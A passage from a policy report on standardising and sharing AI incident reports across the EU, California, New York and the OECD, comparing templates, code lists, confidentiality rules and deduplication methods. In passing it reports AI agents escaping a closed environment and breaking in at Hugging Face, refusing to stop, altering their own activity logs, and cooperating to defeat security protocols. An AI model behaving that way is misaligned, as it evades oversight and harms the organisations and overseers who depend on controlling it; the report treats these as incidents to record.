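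| Coders often choose the same two codes together | The codes overlap, or one event often leads to the other | Read a sample, then merge the codes or explain when both apply |
| A model's codes change when it runs again | The instructions are ambiguous, or the model is unreliable | Clarify the instructions, test them on new reports and have a person decide the changing cases |
| Few reports are "other", but some codes look odd | Coders are forcing reports into the nearest category | Allow "no suitable code" and check a sample against the originals |
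| A total jumps just after a new codebook or model comes into use | The coding changed, and the incidents may not have | Code one sample of reports both ways and publish the difference |
| Records name a definite cause where reports express doubt | Coders or software have dropped the qualification | Restore "potential" or "alleged" and recheck similar records |

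## Aligning the forms, maintaining the codes and sharing the reports

Authorities that want comparable incident data can recode reports after companies file them, or agree on common questions beforehand. An authority can recode even old reports without anyone else's consent, but recoding cannot add information that companies were never asked for. Common questions can collect that information, but only in future reports, and several governments have to accept them.

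Agreement becomes more valuable as the number of forms grows. According to Wei and Heim, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which are duplicates. Matching every pair of 45 forms would take 990 crosswalks, while matching each form to one common record would take 45. Recoding is still manageable for the five AI regimes in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, which would need 10 crosswalks to match every pair or 5 to match each to a common record.

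### Common questions with national options in finance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, had a similar problem with reports of cyberattacks and other operational failures. Its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items in four groups: who reported and to whom, what happened, what damage it did, and what caused it. Of these, 48 are essential at some stage of reporting and 39 are optional. FIRE offers a common form and common codes, but it does not set deadlines or a common threshold for when an incident must be reported.

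Each authority decides whether to use FIRE. It can make optional items compulsory, use part of a code list, or rename items in its own language as long as the meaning stays the same. But if it wants full alignment, it cannot add its own questions, because each addition gives companies another local difference to handle. The OECD's framework, by contrast, allows national additions.

Several features of FIRE would help with AI reports:

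| Feature | How it works in FIRE | Use for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Every report gives the version of the format it follows | Analysts can tell which code list applied |
| Recipients | The report lists the authorities receiving it and those that received earlier reports on the incident | California can see that New York already has an account of the same event |
| Forwarding | An authority that passes on a report adds its own name and the new recipient's | Nobody mistakes a forwarded copy for a new report |
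| Named code lists | For the type of company, the report gives both the code and the list it comes from | Authorities can keep local codes without confusing them |

The FSB introduced the last of these because it found no existing industry classification that suited everyone. It also published a machine-readable version with validation rules that let software catch inconsistent answers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) explains that FIRE's initial, intermediate and final phases reflect both how far the incident has progressed and how reliable the information is likely to be.

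Officials and companies took 18 months to develop FIRE. They estimated that more than 80% of the items would need little or moderate design work, and held several rounds of workshops on the rest. An AI format could probably start the same way, with quick agreement on dates and identifiers but longer talks about severity and cause.

The FSB (2025) received only 16 responses to its consultation. They broadly supported its aims, but that doesn't mean countries will adopt FIRE. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to find out how authorities and companies have fared with it. Even if no country adopts FIRE, a bank can use it as the middle column of a crosswalk between the forms it has to fill in.

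### Three templates for AI incidents

Besides the Commission's and the OECD's templates, Sidhu and colleagues examined a proposal from CSET, the research centre behind the AI Harm Framework. The table combines their findings with details from the CSET proposal:

| | Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end and detection | First known occurrence | Start and end |
| System | Product numbers and software version | Use, autonomy and interacting systems | Technical documents on the system, model and data |
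| Cause | Open questions first, root cause in the final report | Detailed categories from the start | Technical factors and other factors, recorded separately |
| People affected | Users | A broad list of groups | All affected stakeholders |

Dixon and Frase (2025) set out CSET's proposal in *AI Incidents*. They chose nine components that they thought people in many sectors could use easily: the type of event, type of harm, mechanism of harm, severity, technical information, context, people and organisations involved, response, and ethical impact. Severity has seven factors, including how long the harm lasted, whether anyone can remedy it and how many people were exposed. Members of the public would get a shorter form.

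The proposal uses the OECD's seven types of harm, so a crosswalk between those two lists is simple. The types of event need more care. Dixon and Frase would require reports of harm and near misses, and call both "incidents" for brevity. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an intersection with no other cars. Under CSET's earlier AI Harm Framework, a car that ran a red light on an empty road was a "harm issue", not a near miss. Frase co-wrote both documents, so even one institution's codes need dated definitions.

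Sidhu and colleagues also found questions that reporters could interpret in different ways. For example, the "end date" on the Commission's form could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They define it in their own template as the day the system returned to normal. That definition is clear, but a patient may still be in hospital weeks later, so an authority that wants to measure how long harm lasts also needs the date the harm stopped.

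Their template has two features that any authority could copy. The authority gives the initial report an identifier, and the company quotes it in follow-up and final reports. The company also marks each date, each number of people affected and the economic damage as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". If it enters 4,000 affected users as an estimate in March and 3,200 as a known figure in May, an analyst can see that the company refined its figure and that the number of affected users did not fall.

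"Unknown" could still mean either that the company is investigating or that it has given up. The type of report helps distinguish the two, because the company may well supply a date missing from an initial report later, but probably not one missing from a final report. The identifier connects reports only within one authority's files, since California and New York would each assign their own number to the same event.

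The template introduces another list of harms. It has separate codes for discrimination and privacy, which the OECD combines under rights, but none for critical infrastructure, so a water plant shutdown would go under "other". Sidhu and colleagues present the template as a starting point, and replacing its harm codes with the shared list would avoid another crosswalk.

### How the purpose of a report affects its contents

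Templates differ partly because of disagreement about what reports are for. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish three purposes. If an authority only wants to find cases worth investigating, a date and a short description may be enough. If it wants to explain a failure from the report itself, it needs technical details and evidence about the cause. If it wants to find patterns, it needs the same facts about every case, such as the system's use and its safeguards.

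Wei and Heim also distinguish between learning from failures and holding companies accountable. Systems that try to do both are rare, because people are less candid when an admission could lead to a fine. For example, American aviation staff can report safety problems to a voluntary system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

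Copying this design does not guarantee success. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that companies may keep fewer records if they fear the records will be used against them in court.

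A required field for the root cause may produce a cautious legal statement instead of an engineer's best guess. CSET recommends that an independent agency establish facts that are not apparent when a company files its report. According to GovAI, the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation.

Two channels that use the same codes would be more realistic for now. The compulsory form would mainly cover facts that an authority can check, such as dates, systems and injuries. A voluntary channel, run by a body that cannot issue fines, would collect near misses and tentative explanations. Analysts could search both channels for the same kind of failure but should publish separate totals.

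### Who could maintain the codes

Someone has to decide what to do when coders repeatedly find that no code fits. A permanent maintenance organisation does this for MedDRA, the drug safety dictionary. Companies fund it through annual subscriptions that rise with their revenue, while regulators use the dictionary for free. The organisation decides on users' change requests for both of the year's releases, but it changes the upper levels only in March, so the categories used for broad totals change less often.

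No AI body has an equivalent role, and a public mandate to create one is hard to find. The main candidates have different strengths:

- The OECD has the definitions, the 29 criteria and a large collection of news reports to test codes on, but countries do not have to follow its framework.
- ISO, the international standards body, has standards on managing AI and handling security incidents. Sidhu and colleagues used these for their guidelines on monitoring, but their comparison of reporting templates did not include an ISO form.
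- CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the AI Act. These deal with matters such as risk management and record-keeping inside companies, and would apply mainly to the EU.
- The international network of government AI institutes has technical expertise, but its work has centred on testing models, not collecting incident reports.

The OECD is the best host of the four, provided that the authorities receiving the reports decide on changes to the codes. Those authorities know which codes cause trouble and would have to apply the new ones. They should also pay for the work. MedDRA has thousands of paying users, but an AI code list might depend on a few large developers, which could then have too much influence over the categories for their own failures. Relying on borrowed staff is also risky. The ICAO requested help with its aviation database, but its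 requests were unsuccessful.

Suppose the authorities split "loss of control" into "escape from a closed environment" and "refusal to stop". The maintainer would publish both definitions, the date of the change and a new row in the crosswalk. Someone with access to the original text would then have to recode five older reports. If confidentiality rules keep the text in California, the maintainer cannot recode California's reports. Each authority therefore has to recode its own reports and send the new codes to the others.

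### What authorities may share

California's rules are in its Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but this does not by itself stop Cal OES from sharing them with other authorities.

A separate clause lets Cal OES or the state's attorney general send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". When sending reports, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The clause does not mention foreign authorities, and "state agencies" most naturally means California's own, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could send a full report to the EU's AI Office or to New York.

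Anyone designing a joint database will first need to check New York's confidentiality rules separately, because the state's use of California's definition does not determine what it may disclose.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. Lawyers would have to decide whether an American state agency qualifies. Even if one does, an agreement under Article 78 could let the EU send information to California without giving Cal OES any new power to send information back.

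From 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES has to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the annual report should count the two separately. It could also give totals for each legal trigger and for incidents involving internal use, because California's short form already collects both.

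Annual totals will not be enough to count the distinct events across states. Suppose California reports three incidents, New York three and Illinois two. Because one event can be reportable in all three states, there could be anywhere from three to eight distinct events. Narrowing that range would require a way to match individual reports.

### Exchanging codes when the text is confidential

Codes reveal less than a full description, but they can still identify an incident. The codes "agent", "loss of control" and "test or research", combined with the date July 2026, would identify OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A list of coded incidents could also reveal new facts about a known case, such as an injury the company had not disclosed. Authorities should therefore keep coded records of single incidents confidential and publish only totals large enough that individual companies can't be identified.

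Authorities may need very little information to find duplicates. A developer could create a random number for each event and put it on every report of that event, wherever it files. California and New York could then compare their lists of numbers and count each match once. The comparison would reveal only that both states had a report of the same event. This method works only if developers use the same number each time, so the authorities would have to make it a required field.

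Coded records also won't contain answers to questions that nobody expected. In the earlier invented example, authorities wanted to know whether four agents could alter their own activity logs. The AI Office could send this question to California, where an official would read the confidential reports and reply "yes", "no" or "not stated" for each event. The AI Office would learn whether the weakness was widespread, and the text would stay in California. Such replies would need the same legal basis as other coded records, but with a dozen reports a year they would take little staff time.

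Some details should stay confidential even when the law allows authorities to share them. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about security weaknesses can be dangerous, while information about safety hazards is essential for learning. If an agent escaped through an unrepaired flaw, an authority could circulate the code "loss of control" immediately and wait until the flaw is repaired to describe how the agent escaped.

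### Changes that would affect the count

California can also accept federal reporting in place of its own. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. The federal rule does not have to require any report to California.

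This would spare developers from filing twice, but it could also make California's total fall without any change in safety. If six developers each have one incident a year and three of them switch to a federal system, the number of reports Cal OES receives drops from six to three. The federal and state forms could also use different questions or codes, even if their standards are equivalent. Cal OES should therefore arrange access to coded federal records before it designates a federal rule, and its annual report should show how many developers report under that rule instead.

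California may also change its own reporting duty. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, includes a recommendation to expand incident reporting. It gives no new fields or thresholds, so a crosswalk has nothing to add yet. If legislators widen the duty, the number of reports will probably rise. Analysts will then need the legal trigger for each report to separate events that were already reportable from those the new rules added.

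State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. California's current form has no question about how many agents took part or whether they cooperated, so a revised form could add both.

### Standardising early without freezing the categories

There is a good argument for waiting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. Code lists have the same weakness. The OECD's lists were only a year old when OpenAI's agents escaped, and they had no code for an escape. Sidhu and colleagues add that frequent revisions make it harder to compare one year with the next.

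Waiting is also costly, as Perset and colleagues warned, because companies and authorities that align their systems later would have to change software, retrain staff and convert old files. Early choices also tend to last. According to *Trust but Verify*, California's initial decisions, including how it sorts incident information, will shape the way it manages AI risks for years.

The two arguments apply to different parts of a report. Coders can replace a poor category with a better one as long as the authority keeps the original text, but they usually cannot make up for a question the form left out.

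Authorities should therefore agree now on the questions in their forms and leave the answer categories open to revision. The most urgent additions are a shared event number, a list of who else received the report, when and how the company learned of the incident, and a way to mark answers as known or estimated. Authorities can add these without agreeing on what counts as serious harm or how to classify an AI agent.

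The Commission can still add such questions easily, because its form for high-risk systems is a draft and companies will have little reason to use it before December 2027. California's law lists four items that its reporting mechanism must include and does not appear to rule out others. Cal OES could start with optional questions, which would leave developers' legal duties unchanged.
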